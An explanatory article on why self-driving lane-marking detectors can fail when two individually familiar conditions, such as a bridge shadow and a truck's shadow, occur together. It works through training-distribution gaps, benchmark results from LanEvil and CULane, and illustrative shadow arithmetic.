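# Combined rare conditions and distribution shift in self-driving perception

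## Perception systems, training data and rare conditions

A self-driving car keeps its lane partly by using neural networks, trained on example pictures of roads, to find the painted markings in camera images. On a motorway in bright sun, such a car might follow the lines through the shadow of a bridge, and later through the shadow that a truck in the next lane casts lengthwise over one of them. It might then lose the line when the truck draws level just before another bridge and both shadows fall on the road ahead at once, a combination that appears in few or none of the network's training pictures.

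The scene is an illustration, not a recorded accident, but its parts are ordinary. Honda's owner page *Road Departure Mitigation System Limitations* warns that the car may miss lane markings when the shadows of adjacent objects, including vehicles, run parallel to the lines. A separate entry covers sudden changes between light and dark, such as at a tunnel entrance or in the shadows of trees and buildings. Kia's *Limitations of Lane Keeping Assist* lists a vehicle's shadow covering the lane. Neither page lists the two kinds of shadow together. One shadow may be enough to make these cars lose the line, so the illustration assumes a somewhat better detector than the manuals describe.

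A *condition* here means one describable feature of a scene that can affect perception, such as a bridge shadow, rain or a truck alongside. A *combination* means two or more conditions in the same scene.

### What perception takes in and puts out

Safety engineers often divide the work of an autonomous vehicle into stages. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a model in which sensors capture data, perception turns the data into concepts the system can reason over, planning chooses a course of action, and low-level controllers carry it out.

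Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distances with laser light, and radar measures range and speed even in bad weather, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), which counts lane detection among the core perception tasks. In the classical modular design described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), perception outputs a list of classified objects, the drivable area, and the positions and velocities of nearby road users. For lane keeping, the planner steers by the position of each line relative to the car, so if perception places a line half a metre from the paint, the planner aims for the wrong place.

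Some newer cars no longer have this division. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* recounts how Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, in which developers train perception and planning jointly. It also describes EMMA, a research model from the robotaxi company Waymo that maps raw camera data directly to planned paths, detected objects and elements of the road layout. The change matters less for combinations of rare conditions than one might expect, because both designs learn their behaviour from training examples. It does affect where a fault becomes visible. An engineer can inspect a modular car's lane-line output, but in an end-to-end network a lost lane line may show up only as a bad path.

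Shadows affect cameras more than other sensors. Lidar supplies its own light, and many cars also carry detailed maps, so they rely less on perception. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar inputs over time to produce descriptions of the scene, including objects, for later tasks. A car can therefore sometimes still locate a lane when its line disappears from the camera image.

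### Fitting a network to labelled images

To build a lane detector, developers collect road images and mark the true position of the lines in each one as its label. The detector is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network computes a predicted line for each image, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. The *training distribution* is the range of scenes from which the developers drew their images, together with the frequency of each kind of scene.

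The target of all this adjustment is a low average loss, and in an average a rare kind of scene weighs very little. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) writes the point as a formula. Divide the scenes into groups G, let π_G be the share of scenes in group G, and let R_G(h) be the average loss of model h on that group. The overall risk is then

$$R(h) = \sum_G \pi_G \, R_G(h)$$

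Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a training set holds 100,000 images, two of which show both a bridge shadow and a truck shadow. A detector that fails on both of these images and on 1 per cent of the rest has an overall error of about 1.002 per cent. A detector that handles double shadows as well as everything else has an error of 1 per cent, so the overall figure alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

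The same paper proves a lemma about the model that minimises overall risk. Any other model from the same family either has the same risk in every group as this model or does worse on at least one. Otherwise its weighted average risk would be lower, and the first model would not be the minimum. A detector from that family that does better on double shadows than the minimiser must therefore do worse on some other group. In the invented dataset, fixing both double-shadow failures would still raise overall risk if it caused three new failures among the other 99,998 images. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) states that minimising average loss often gives poor performance on minority subgroups.

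This trade-off arises only if the model with the lowest overall risk still makes errors on double shadows. A large network may fit all 100,000 images, including the two rare ones, but fitting those two does not determine how it will treat a third with a longer truck or a lower sun. If a group has no images, its term drops out of the sum, and training does not directly constrain the network on that group. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes this point about world models, which are networks that predict the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. World models that agree everywhere on the training data may disagree on new combinations. A low average error is therefore little evidence of whether the detector will succeed or fail under a double shadow.

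### Distribution shift and out-of-distribution inputs

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the scenes a system encounters in use and those it was trained on. Hodge and colleagues distinguish several forms. In a covariate shift, the frequency of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In a semantic shift, the labels change because a new class appears or an existing one is redefined. Lane markings under shadow are a covariate shift, because the shadow changes the image but not the position of the paint, so the correct output stays the same.

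An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is very improbable under the training distribution or absent from it. This is different from being outside a car's *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated roads, weather, light and traffic in which a driving system is meant to work. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it. The double shadow resembles the rare European sign. It falls within an ODD of "motorways, daylight, dry weather", so a check of weather, hour and road type would not flag it.

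Nor does a scene have to become more common to catch a network out. Cars in service might meet double shadows exactly as often as the cars that collected the data, and the collection might still hold none, because it is finite. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares this with studying a lottery through a million purchased tickets. The sample will probably contain no million-dollar prize, though such prizes are a real part of the lottery and the part people care about most. (Phil Koopman has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years.)

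### New objects, new conditions, new combinations

Scenes can be unfamiliar in quite different ways, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The simplest case is a new object. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, gives the example of an elephant on an American city street. No training image contains the object, and anyone looking at the scene would understand why the car was having trouble.

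In other scenes the objects are familiar but a condition is new, as when a network trained only on sunny days is used in rain. Koopman's team found a real example in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained on scenes with rain or construction zones, where people wear such clothes.

With a new combination, every object and every condition is familiar, and only their meeting is new. Write A for "a bridge shadow lies on the road" and B for "a truck's shadow lies on the road". The *marginal frequencies* P(A) and P(B) are the shares of training images that contain each condition at all. The *joint frequency* P(A and B) is the share that contains both. The difficulty is then

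P(A) and P(B) both well above zero, P(A and B) close to zero.

The invented dataset of 100,000 images shows what this looks like in counts:

| | No truck shadow | Truck shadow | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bridge shadow | 95,002 | 2,998 | 98,000 |
| Bridge shadow | 1,998 | 2 | 2,000 |
| All | 97,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |

Here P(A) is 0.02, P(B) is 0.03 and P(A and B) is 0.00002. An engineer who checks the data one condition at a time finds 2,000 images with bridge shadows and 3,000 with truck shadows, and may well conclude that this is enough. If the two conditions were independent, about 60 images would have both (0.02 × 0.03 × 100,000). Only two do, perhaps because the collecting cars drove the route with the bridges on Sundays, when there were few trucks. The table doesn't show how often real conditions coincide, which has to be measured.

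Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) define the same situation more strictly in *Compositional Risk Minimization* and call it compositional shift. They describe each image by its combination of attributes and set two requirements. First, images with a given combination must look the same in training and in use, so that only the frequencies of the combinations differ. Second, some combinations that occur in use must be absent from training, although each of their attributes appears there in other combinations. In their running example, the training images show waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the test adds waterbirds on land. *Compositional generalisation* is correct performance on such new combinations of elements seen in training.

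Mahajan and colleagues contrast this with the more commonly studied setting in which every group occurs in training, though some are much rarer than others. A dataset with two double shadows formally belongs to that milder setting, but in practice it is close to a dataset with none.

A picture in Koopman's essay helps show why combinations are hard to spot. It plots training data as two clusters, one for dry roads and one for wet. A damp road falls in the gap between the clusters, and a frozen or flooded one falls far outside both. A double shadow can fall well within the familiar range for both bridge shadows and truck shadows, so the gap in the training data appears only when the two are plotted against each other.

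### Edge cases and corner cases

The industry usually calls troublesome situations "edge cases" or "corner cases". In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) found no unified definition of an edge case and reported that the literature often uses the two terms interchangeably.

Writers who distinguish edge cases from corner cases disagree about what makes a corner case. In older engineering usage, an edge case pushes one variable to its minimum or maximum, and a corner case does this to two or more variables at once, like the corner of a box. An example is a loudspeaker that distorts only at full volume and full bass. Rahmani and colleagues report another definition, in which a corner case arises when several individually normal conditions coincide, such as moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking. The double shadow is a corner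 case by this definition but not by the older one, because neither shadow is extreme. A test plan that covers only combinations of extreme values could therefore miss it.

Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represent or leave out, whether or not it is rare, extreme or unusual to a person. Ordinary features can therefore form an edge case if the system was not trained on their combination. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, also start from the data distribution because, they argue, sorting difficult scenes into categories by example does not scale.

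Koopman gives the example of a person standing beside a stop sign with a hand on the pole. Any respectable training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a loose pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow". The two scenes may differ little except at the base of the pole. High-visibility clothing or a visible construction zone would help tell them apart, but the zone may be around a corner.

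The hand-held pole changes what the car should do, whereas the double shadow only makes the right answer harder to find. Both are new combinations, but a network could handle one well and the other poorly.

Koopman also holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an autonomous vehicle is by definition an encounter with an edge case. Defined that broadly, the term cannot explain a particular failure, because it applies to every such failure. Hodge and colleagues allow for another cause, in which a model has enough pictures of a traffic sign but fails to learn it because of how its developers set up the training. Showing that a missing combination of conditions caused a failure requires counting how often that combination appears in the training data and, ideally, showing that the car can handle each condition alone.

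### Assisted and driverless cars

When a system loses track of a lane line, the consequences depend on whether a person is watching the road. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The driver remains responsible throughout, and UNECE acknowledges that such a system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions. If the system detects that it has passed one of its declared limits, it must go into stand-by and notify the driver immediately. If it reaches such a limit and a front tyre starts to drift over a marking, it must avoid a sudden loss of steering support and warn the driver with light and either sound or vibration.

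These duties help only if the system recognises the limit. Manufacturers must also document any declared limit that the system cannot detect and justify why the car is still safe, but they cannot declare a combination they never thought of. Safety then depends on the driver. UNECE warns that the better a system is, the more drivers will tend to trust it and the less closely they will supervise it. A rare combination is likely to occur after a long stretch of faultless driving, when the driver's attention is at its lowest.

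A driverless car has no human driver to fall back on. Under UNECE's definitions, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because it can manage all situations "reasonably expected" within its ODD without input from a driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for such systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require them to match or exceed a competent human driver. It is surely reasonable to expect a truck passing near a bridge on a motorway, whether or not the training data include one.

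The car must then find the lane by other means or recognise that it has lost the lane. Waymo (2026) argues, from more than 200 million miles of its own driving, that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless operation at scale, and combines them with lidar and radar. Waymo is defending its own design, but its reasoning applies well to the shadow case. Recognising the loss may be harder. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be over-confident on inputs it was not trained for, and a car that is confident of a wrong line will keep following it.

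## How a shadow disturbs lane-marking detection

A shadow changes how much light reaches the paint on the road, and therefore the brightness values a detector uses to locate the line. Whether this produces a wrong line depends on how the detector uses those values. Simple arithmetic shows which designs are bound to fail in shadow and which might work.

### One shadow in numbers

The brightness of a road surface in an image is roughly proportional to the light falling on it, multiplied by the fraction it reflects. As an illustration, take 100,000 lux in full sun and 10,000 lux in the shade (lux measures the light that falls on a surface), and let asphalt reflect 10 per cent and paint 50 per cent. In relative units:

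| | Asphalt | Paint | Paint divided by asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Shade | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |

Shaded paint is only half as bright as sunlit asphalt, although paint is five times as bright as its surroundings in either light.

The simplest detector treats every pixel above a fixed brightness as paint. It fails on this road because the sunlit asphalt is brighter than the shaded paint, so any threshold low enough to include the shaded paint also includes the sunlit asphalt. Brightening the whole image first does not help, because applying the same adjustment to every pixel leaves the sunlit asphalt brighter.

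A detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours is much more likely to find the line. If it compares them by ratio, the line is equally clear in sun and shade. If it subtracts, as many edge detectors do, the difference between asphalt and paint shrinks from 40,000 units in the sun to 4,000 in the shade, and a threshold tuned to sunny roads may discard it.

The shadow's border causes trouble for both kinds. Sunlit asphalt is 9,000 units brighter than shaded asphalt, a ratio of 10, so by either measure the border is a stronger edge than the line lying in the shade. Direction and shape can still tell the two apart. A bridge's shadow usually crosses the road, so a detector that looks only for edges running roughly along the lane can ignore it. The edge of a truck's shadow runs along the lane, but it is a single edge, whereas a painted line has two edges close together with something bright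 between them. A detector that looks for bright stripes of the right width should therefore reject the shadow's edge. This detector still fails where a narrow strip of sunlight falls between two shaded areas, because the strip reaches 10,000 units, twice the brightness of paint in the shade. Gaps in a roadside fence or between two separate shadows can produce such strips.

### From the camera image to the line

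A shadow first disturbs detection when the camera exposes the image. If the camera records brightness in steps from 0 to 255 and its exposure is set so that sunlit paint just reaches 255, sunlit asphalt reads 51, shaded paint about 25 and shaded asphalt 5. The line and the road differ by 204 steps in the sun but only 20 in the shade, and sensor noise obscures some of those 20. An exposure five times as long would raise shaded paint to about 128, but sunlit paint and sunlit asphalt would both read 255, so the line would vanish from the sunny part of the image. Cameras built for cars often combine short and long exposures for this reason. Automatic exposure also needs a few frames to adjust, so the first images after a car enters deep shade may be too dark.

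The software next extracts features from the image and marks candidate pixels. A classical pipeline in *Classification of Driver Behaviour Using External Observation Techniques for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) converts the image to greyscale, blurs it to suppress noise, applies an adaptive threshold and then picks out edges. The adaptive threshold is an answer to the failure of the fixed one, because it compares each pixel with its local surroundings. In a common version, the comparison is with the average of a small window around the pixel. Deep inside the shadow that average is close to 1,000, and paint at 5,000 passes easily. Near the border, part of the window lies in the sun. If *f* is the sunlit share of the window, and the paint's own area is small enough to ignore, the average is

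$$10{,}000\,f + 1{,}000\,(1-f) = 1{,}000 + 9{,}000\,f$$

If the rule accepts only pixels at least 1.5 times as bright as this average, it rejects shaded paint once *f*, the fraction of the window in the sun, exceeds about 0.26. Under a bridge, the detector then misses a short piece of line at each end of the shadow. If a truck's shadow ends just beside the line, the detector can miss the line along the shadow's whole length.

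The same pipeline then turns the surviving candidates into a line using RANSAC. This method fits a curve to a few randomly chosen points, counts how many of the others lie close to it, repeats this many times and keeps the curve with the highest count. RANSAC handles scattered false points well, but not false points that themselves form a line. For example, if a dashed marking in the shade left 20 points and the unbroken border of the shadow left 60 (invented counts), RANSAC would choose the border. Another pipeline, *QDCNN* (2025), uses the Hough transform, which finds the straight lines that pass through the most edge pixels, and it has the same weakness.

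Finally, a lane-keeping system can combine each line it detects with the lines from earlier frames. A tracker predicts where the line should appear from its last position and the car's own movement, and gives less weight to measurements far from the prediction. This helps when the system loses the line briefly. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car crosses a 12-metre-wide bridge shadow in 0.4 seconds. But passing a 16-metre truck with a speed advantage of 2 metres per second takes about 8 seconds, by which time a prediction from before the truck is unreliable. If the border of the truck's shadow produces a steady false line throughout, the tracker may start following it.

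### Five families of neural detector

A neural detector uses learned filters instead of hand-written features and thresholds. Its first layer still computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, so a shaded line starts out as a weaker signal. Later layers can compensate for the light level and use context, such as the other lines and the edge of the road, so the weaker signal does not necessarily make the detector miss the line. But the network has to learn this compensation, and training rewards it only if the training images contain shadows.

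Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LanEvil*, a set of tests for lane detectors, sort the main neural methods into five families:

- Segmentation networks classify every pixel as lane or background.
- Keypoint networks find separate points on the markings and then group them into lines.
- Anchor networks start from a set of predefined reference positions and use them to locate the lines.
- Row-wise networks divide each row of the image into cells and choose the cell most likely to contain a given line.
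- Parameter networks output the numbers that describe a curve.

Shadows likely cause different errors in these families. A segmentation network may only leave a gap where the paint is dark, and a later step can bridge that gap. A parameter network produces the whole curve at once, so an error in one stretch can bend the rest.

### The LanEvil tests

*LanEvil* measures the effect of shadows alone unusually directly, though it is now mainly of historical interest because the detectors it tested date from 2018 to 2022. The team built 94 road scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and added 14 types of what the paper calls environmental illusions, in four categories (road damage, traffic obstruction, shadow and reflection). They trained each detector on 40,000 images without these illusions and used another 50,292 images for testing, pairing each altered scene with an unaltered version.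 Because the two versions differ mainly in the added illusion, the drop in score between them is a fair estimate of that illusion's effect.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the benchmark, adds two detectors from 2022. The table gives the shadow results for all seven detectors. Accuracy is the percentage of points on the true lines that the detector places correctly.

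| Detector | Family | Accuracy without shadow | Accuracy with shadow | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (2018) | segmentation | 70.33 | 65.38 | 4.95 |
| UFLD (2020) | row-wise | 74.01 | 67.73 | 6.27 |
| LaneATT (2021) | anchor | 86.07 | 79.48 | 6.59 |
| BezierLaneNet (2022) | parameter | 78.32 | 68.79 | 9.54 |
| GANet (2022) | keypoint | 93.02 | 83.44 | 9.58 |
| LaneFormer (2022, added later) | anchor | 93.41 | 86.20 | 7.21 |
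| CLRNet (2022, added later) | anchor | 91.22 | 84.95 | 6.27 |

The original five detectors lost 7.39 points on average, more than under any other category of illusion. The size of the loss is a poor guide to choosing a detector, because GANet lost the most of the seven and SCNN the least, yet GANet with shadows still scored well above SCNN without them. The figures are also weak evidence about the detector families, because four of the five families are represented by only one detector and the networks differ in other ways too.

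Performance under shadow looks worse on a second score, F1, which falls when a detector misses whole lines or reports lines that aren't there. A line counts as found only if more than 85 per cent of its points are correct, so a shadow that causes errors in a fifth of a line's points makes the entire line a miss. The five detectors lost about 12.4 F1 points under shadow and about 12.8 under reflections, so shadows are the worst of the four categories for accuracy but not for F1.

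It is hard to tell from either score how the errors would affect steering. In the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues count a point as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true one. Their simulated camera has a 90-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, so 20 pixels spans one thirty-second of the distance ahead, if the scoring uses the full image size. A point counted as correct can therefore be 31 centimetres off at 10 metres, and more than a metre and a half off at 50. This tolerance is conventional in the field. *DiffusionLane* (2025), a newer detector, uses the same 20 pixels with an allowance for slanting lines.

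The type of shadow also matters. The four types used come from streetlights, fences, rails and overhead wires, thin objects whose shadows, or the bright gaps between them, look like lane lines. Shadows from bridges and trucks were not included. The four types occur naturally, though researchers have also placed shadows deliberately to mislead detectors. The training images contained no designed shadows, so the 7.39-point loss was measured under a condition that was new to the detectors. A commercial detector trained on years of ordinary sunny roads would probably lose less.

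The loss was larger on real images. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues recorded highways and city streets from a car, selected 1,400 frames covering the 14 types of illusion, and matched them with normal frames. They tested a version of LaneATT trained on TuSimple, a dataset of real highway images. Its accuracy fell by 13.55 points under shadow, about twice the loss of a smaller version of LaneATT in simulation. The test used only one detector and hand-picked frames, and the 2026 paper lists TuSimple as having no shadow coverage, so the shadows were again largely new to the network. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the simulated losses to the simulator alone.

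### Whether the car steers wrongly

*LanEvil* also tests two complete driving systems in the simulated scenes. OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system used in real cars, drove eight scenes, two from each category of illusion, five times each at up to 45 miles per hour. An illusion counted as successful if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. The rate that *LanEvil* highlights, 92.31 per cent of frames, is for road damage, not shadows. Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in six of eight similar scenes. If those scenes had the same mix, at most two of the six stops involved shadows.

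The team got more direct evidence by driving a real, unreleased car through a shadow with its assistance system on. They report a noticeable steering deviation, but a confidentiality agreement kept them from giving details, so the evidence is relevant but anecdotal.

For the 2026 version, the researchers put LaneATT on a small two-wheeled robot and ran it around a table-top road. The robot completed 32 of 40 runs under normal conditions and 9 of 40 with illusions, which were either shadows from adjustable overhead lamps or textured patches that imitated road damage. In the failures they inspected under shadow and reflection, the detector misjudged the centre of the lane and the robot turned the wrong way. The robot used a crude control rule that chose left, right or straight ahead every half second from the position of the lane centre in the image. A car with a tracker and a map would have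 other information to steer by, so the drop from 32 to 9 is better evidence that detection errors can cause steering errors than of how often they do so in traffic.

Both versions of the benchmark mainly change one factor at a time. This makes the shadow figures interpretable, but they describe only one shadow type added to an otherwise unaltered scene. The 2026 paper includes a small pilot that pairs different categories, such as shadow with reflection; none of the pairs combines two shadows.

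### Newer detectors and the CULane dataset

Lane detectors have become much more accurate in shadow. SCNN misplaced about 35 per cent of points in the shadow scenes, while LaneFormer, which is four years newer, misplaced about 14 per cent. LaneFormer was even marginally more accurate in shadow than LaneATT was without it. But the drop in accuracy caused by shadow has not shrunk. LaneFormer's error rate roughly doubled when the shadow appeared, and its accuracy fell by more percentage points than SCNN's. These results only cover designs up to 2022, so they don't measure how the detectors of 2025 and 2026 perform.

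The 2026 paper tests a newer type of system, driving models that combine vision and language to answer questions about short video clips in text. Four of them lost on average only 0.56 points under shadow, the smallest loss of any category. This figure is not comparable to the 7.20 points that the seven lane detectors lost on average, because ChatGPT grades the language models on how closely the meaning of an answer matches the expected one. A model can describe the lane correctly without being able to place its edge to within half a metre. According to the paper, the researchers also fine-tuned these models on the benchmark, which offers only a test set for them, so some of the test scenes may have been in the training data.

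New lane detectors are usually tested on CULane, a dataset of real road images. *GFSR* (2026), which presents one such detector, reports that CULane contains 133,235 frames from more than 55 hours of driving with six vehicles, and covers normal driving and eight difficult scenarios. Shadow is one of the eight, as are crowded roads, dazzling light and night, and papers commonly report a separate score for each scenario.

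A CULane score has its own definition of success. As *SAMIRO* (2025) explains, the evaluation draws both the predicted and the true line as bands 30 pixels wide, and divides the area where the bands overlap by the total area they cover. The prediction counts if the result exceeds 0.5. For two parallel bands that lie *d* pixels apart, the condition is

$$\frac{30-d}{30+d} > 0.5$$

which holds for any *d* below 10. A detector can therefore get full credit for a line that is up to 10 pixels out along its whole length.

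CULane's shadow category also measures something different from *LanEvil*. Detectors normally train on CULane's own training images before being tested on its test images, so the category shows how well they handle the sort of shadows they have already trained on. It has no matched images of the same road without the shadow, so a low score could be due to traffic or worn paint in those frames as much as to the shadow. The 2026 benchmark paper rates CULane's coverage of shadows as only partial. A high score in this category would suggest that a detector handles ordinary shadows well, but would be little evidence of how it handles a bridge and a truck together.

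Recent detectors still perform worse in difficult conditions. *PoseDriver* (2026) reports an F1 score of 63.6 per cent for its medium-sized model in one set of lane tests, but 58.3 in extreme weather and 61.0 at night. It counted a line as found at an overlap of 0.3, a more lenient rule than the one above. Neither category isolates shadow, so these gaps are only a rough guide to its effect. On balance, the evidence suggests that newer detectors miss fewer shaded lines than those of 2018, but it does not show that shadows no longer affect detection.

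### Removing the shadow first

One remedy is to remove the shadow from the image before detection starts. The *QDCNN* pipeline does this, using a network to find the shaded regions before the software looks for edges. In the worked example, a perfect correction would multiply every shaded pixel by ten, returning shaded paint to 50,000 units and shaded asphalt to 10,000. Even the fixed threshold would then work again.

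*Shadow Erosion and Nighttime Adaptability for Camera-Based Automated Driving Applications* (Sabry, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lightens shadows in real time without calibration for a particular camera. The method separates brightness from colour and marks a pixel as shadow if it is darker than both the image's average and a fixed threshold. It then brightens the marked pixels, the darker ones more strongly, and corrects their colours to match.

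Both conditions depend only on brightness, so a patch of fresh black asphalt in full sun can meet them as easily as a shadow can. In the exposure example, even ordinary sunlit asphalt has a value of only 51 out of 255, and a bright sky could push the average above that.

Errors at the shadow's border may be worse. If the tenfold correction reached slightly too far, it would brighten a narrow strip of sunlit asphalt to 100,000 units, twice as bright as sunlit paint. Along a truck's shadow, that strip would run parallel to the lane and form a false line. Sabry and colleagues use a gentler correction, but any method that treats the two sides of a border differently carries some of this risk. They also observe that wide views from a vehicle contain shadows of varying darkness, which are hard to correct all at once.

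Sabry and colleagues measured lower contrast after their method than after CLAHE, a widely used technique that strengthens local contrast. On 30 sunny images with pronounced shadows, the standard deviation of brightness was 21.65 after their method and 51.69 after CLAHE. Some of that reduction is intended, since lightening a shadow brings it closer to the sunlit road. But because the measure covers the whole image, it cannot show whether the contrast between paint and asphalt survived. They also warn that their method may lose contrast and detail.

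They also ran a driving task, which is a better test. They trained a network to mark the drivable area of the road, once with images processed by their method and once with images processed by CLAHE, and their method gave the better result. But all 990 images in each version showed roads at night, and the task was to find the road surface. The experiment did not test whether the method helps a detector find a painted line in daytime shade.

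## Why two conditions handled separately can fail together

A lane detector can pass one test with a bridge shadow and another with a truck shadow, yet lose the lane line when both are present. Together, the two conditions may form a misleading pattern that neither forms alone. Each may remove the cue the detector uses to handle the other. Or the detector may tolerate the loss caused by each condition alone but not the combined loss. The bridge-and-truck examples below are illustrations with invented figures.

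### A pattern that neither condition contains

A bridge that crosses the road casts its shadow across the lane. An elevated slip road running alongside the motorway instead casts a shadow with a long edge parallel to the lane. The truck's shadow also has such an edge, and the two edges can fall close together.

Suppose the sun is directly to the left of the road, 53 degrees above the horizon, so that each metre of height casts 0.75 metres of shadow. A truck 4 metres tall is in the lane to the left of the car, and its shadow reaches 3 metres beyond its right-hand side. Further left is the slip road, which is 8 metres wide and has its underside 20 metres above the ground, so its shadow is shifted 15 metres to the right. If the slip road's far edge is 11.88 metres to the left of the truck's right-hand side, its shadow begins 15 − 11.88 = 3.12 metres to the right of the truck. Sunlight that passes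 beneath the slip road and just over the truck reaches a strip of asphalt 12 centimetres wide between the two shadows.

Painted lane lines are commonly 10 to 15 centimetres wide. With the light values used earlier, the sunlit strip is ten times as bright as the shaded asphalt around it (10,000 units against 1,000), while paint in the shade is only five times as bright as the asphalt around it. A detector that selects the bright stripe of the right width that contrasts most with its surroundings will therefore select the sunlit strip instead of the painted line.

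The same detector handles the slip road's shadow or the truck's shadow alone. Each creates only one edge between sun and shade in this part of the lane, and a stripe needs two edges close together.

If the car's lane starts 0.6 metres from the truck and is 3.6 metres wide, its right-hand line is 4.2 metres from the truck. The false line is more than a metre closer to the truck. Using it moves the computed centre of the lane from 2.40 to 1.83 metres from the truck, so the car steers more than half a metre towards the truck.

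Real shadows are less sharp than this. The sun is a disc about half a degree across, so a shadow's edge blurs with distance from the object, here over roughly 6 centimetres for the truck and 29 for the slip road. The strip would therefore have one soft side, but its brightest point would still get about 87 per cent of the direct sunlight and be almost nine times as bright as the shade. The strip disappears if the truck drifts 12 centimetres to the right, and the sun's movement can change the width of the gap by several centimetres a minute, so an engineer who returned an hour later to investigate would probably not find it.

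In a similar case from simulation, Zhang and colleagues noticed while designing the shadows for *LanEvil* that the lit area between the shadows of two power lines could look like a lane marking. A single wire casts only a dark line, so the bright strip appears only when both wires cast shadows. The main shadow scores average over several shadow types, so they don't show how often such patterns mislead a detector. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) reports that three detectors of different designs mistook bright strips inside a shaded area for lane markings.

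### Conditions that remove each other's backups

Many systems can find the lane in more than one way. For example, a system might use either the painted line or the edge of the road, such as a kerb or barrier, and need only one of them. It can still use the road edge when a bridge shadow weakens the paint signal, and it can still use the paint when a truck between the car and the road edge hides the edge. When the shadow and the truck occur together, the system may be unable to use either. The same can happen if the backup is a clearer stretch of markings further ahead and the truck blocks the view of it.

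Suppose that the system fails to read the paint in 1 per cent of sunlit scenes and 40 per cent of shaded ones, and that it fails to find the road edge in 5 per cent of scenes without a truck and 90 per cent of those with one. If the two failures are independent, the system loses the lane at a rate equal to their product:

| Scene | Paint fails | Road edge fails | Lane lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
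| Bridge shadow | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Truck | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Both | 40% | 90% | 36% |

An engineer who looks only at the final output sees 98 per cent success under the bridge shadow and has little reason to suspect that the paint reader fails in two scenes out of five. Logging each cue separately would reveal the weakness before anyone tests both conditions together.

More sensors help only if the same condition does not disable them too. Lidar emits its own light, so shade affects it less, but the truck blocks its view of the kerb just as it blocks the camera's. A detailed map is a better backup, as long as the car's position estimate is accurate.

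Some evidence from driving suggests that the effect of an obstruction depends on what it hides. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) covered part of the camera image in real recordings, either over a hazard in the car's path or elsewhere, and tested AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive, two planners that turn camera images into driving actions. In 1,040 night scenes, covering the hazard raised the collision rate by 4.4 percentage points for AutoVLA and 9.0 for Qwen-Drive. Qwen-Drive made less progress with the hazard covered, which is the safer response, but at night the reduction was only 0.51 metres, about half as much as by day. In rain the change in collisions was not statistically significant, though there were only 186 such scenes. An artificial patch over a hazard is quite different from a truck in front of a kerb, so the study supports the general idea but not the figures in the table.

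*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated case in which heavy cloud, rain, fog and darkness coincided with a partly hidden stop sign. The perception system detected the sign so late that the situation became unsafe. The loss of backups may explain the delay, but a single run with every condition switched on cannot show whether darkness alone would have caused it.

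### Small losses that cross a threshold

Two conditions can also fail together when no new pattern appears and no cue vanishes. Suppose that a detector's chance of finding the line depends on a score *s*, which measures how strong the evidence for the line is, through the logistic function:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

This curve is almost flat at high scores and steepest around zero. In this example, a clear scene has a score of 6, and each shadow subtracts 2.5, whether or not the other is present.

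| Scene | Score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 99.8% |
| One shadow | 3.5 | 97.1% |
| Both shadows | 1 | 73.1% |

One shadow causes a loss of 2.7 points, but two together cause a loss of 26.7, compared with 5.4 if their separate losses simply added. The second shadow lowers the score by the same amount as the first, but on a steeper part of the curve, where the same change in score causes a larger loss.

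Psychologists know this effect from memory research. *Discourse on measurement* shows that two influences whose effects on memory strength add up can seem to interact when measured by the probability of recall, because the relation between strength and recall is nonlinear.

Success rates near 100 per cent hide how much margin remains. A second detector with a clear-scene score of 4 would succeed 98.2 per cent of the time, only 1.6 percentage points below the first, so a test on clear roads would barely distinguish them. With both shadows, its score would fall to −1 and its success rate to 26.9 per cent, 46 points below the first detector's.

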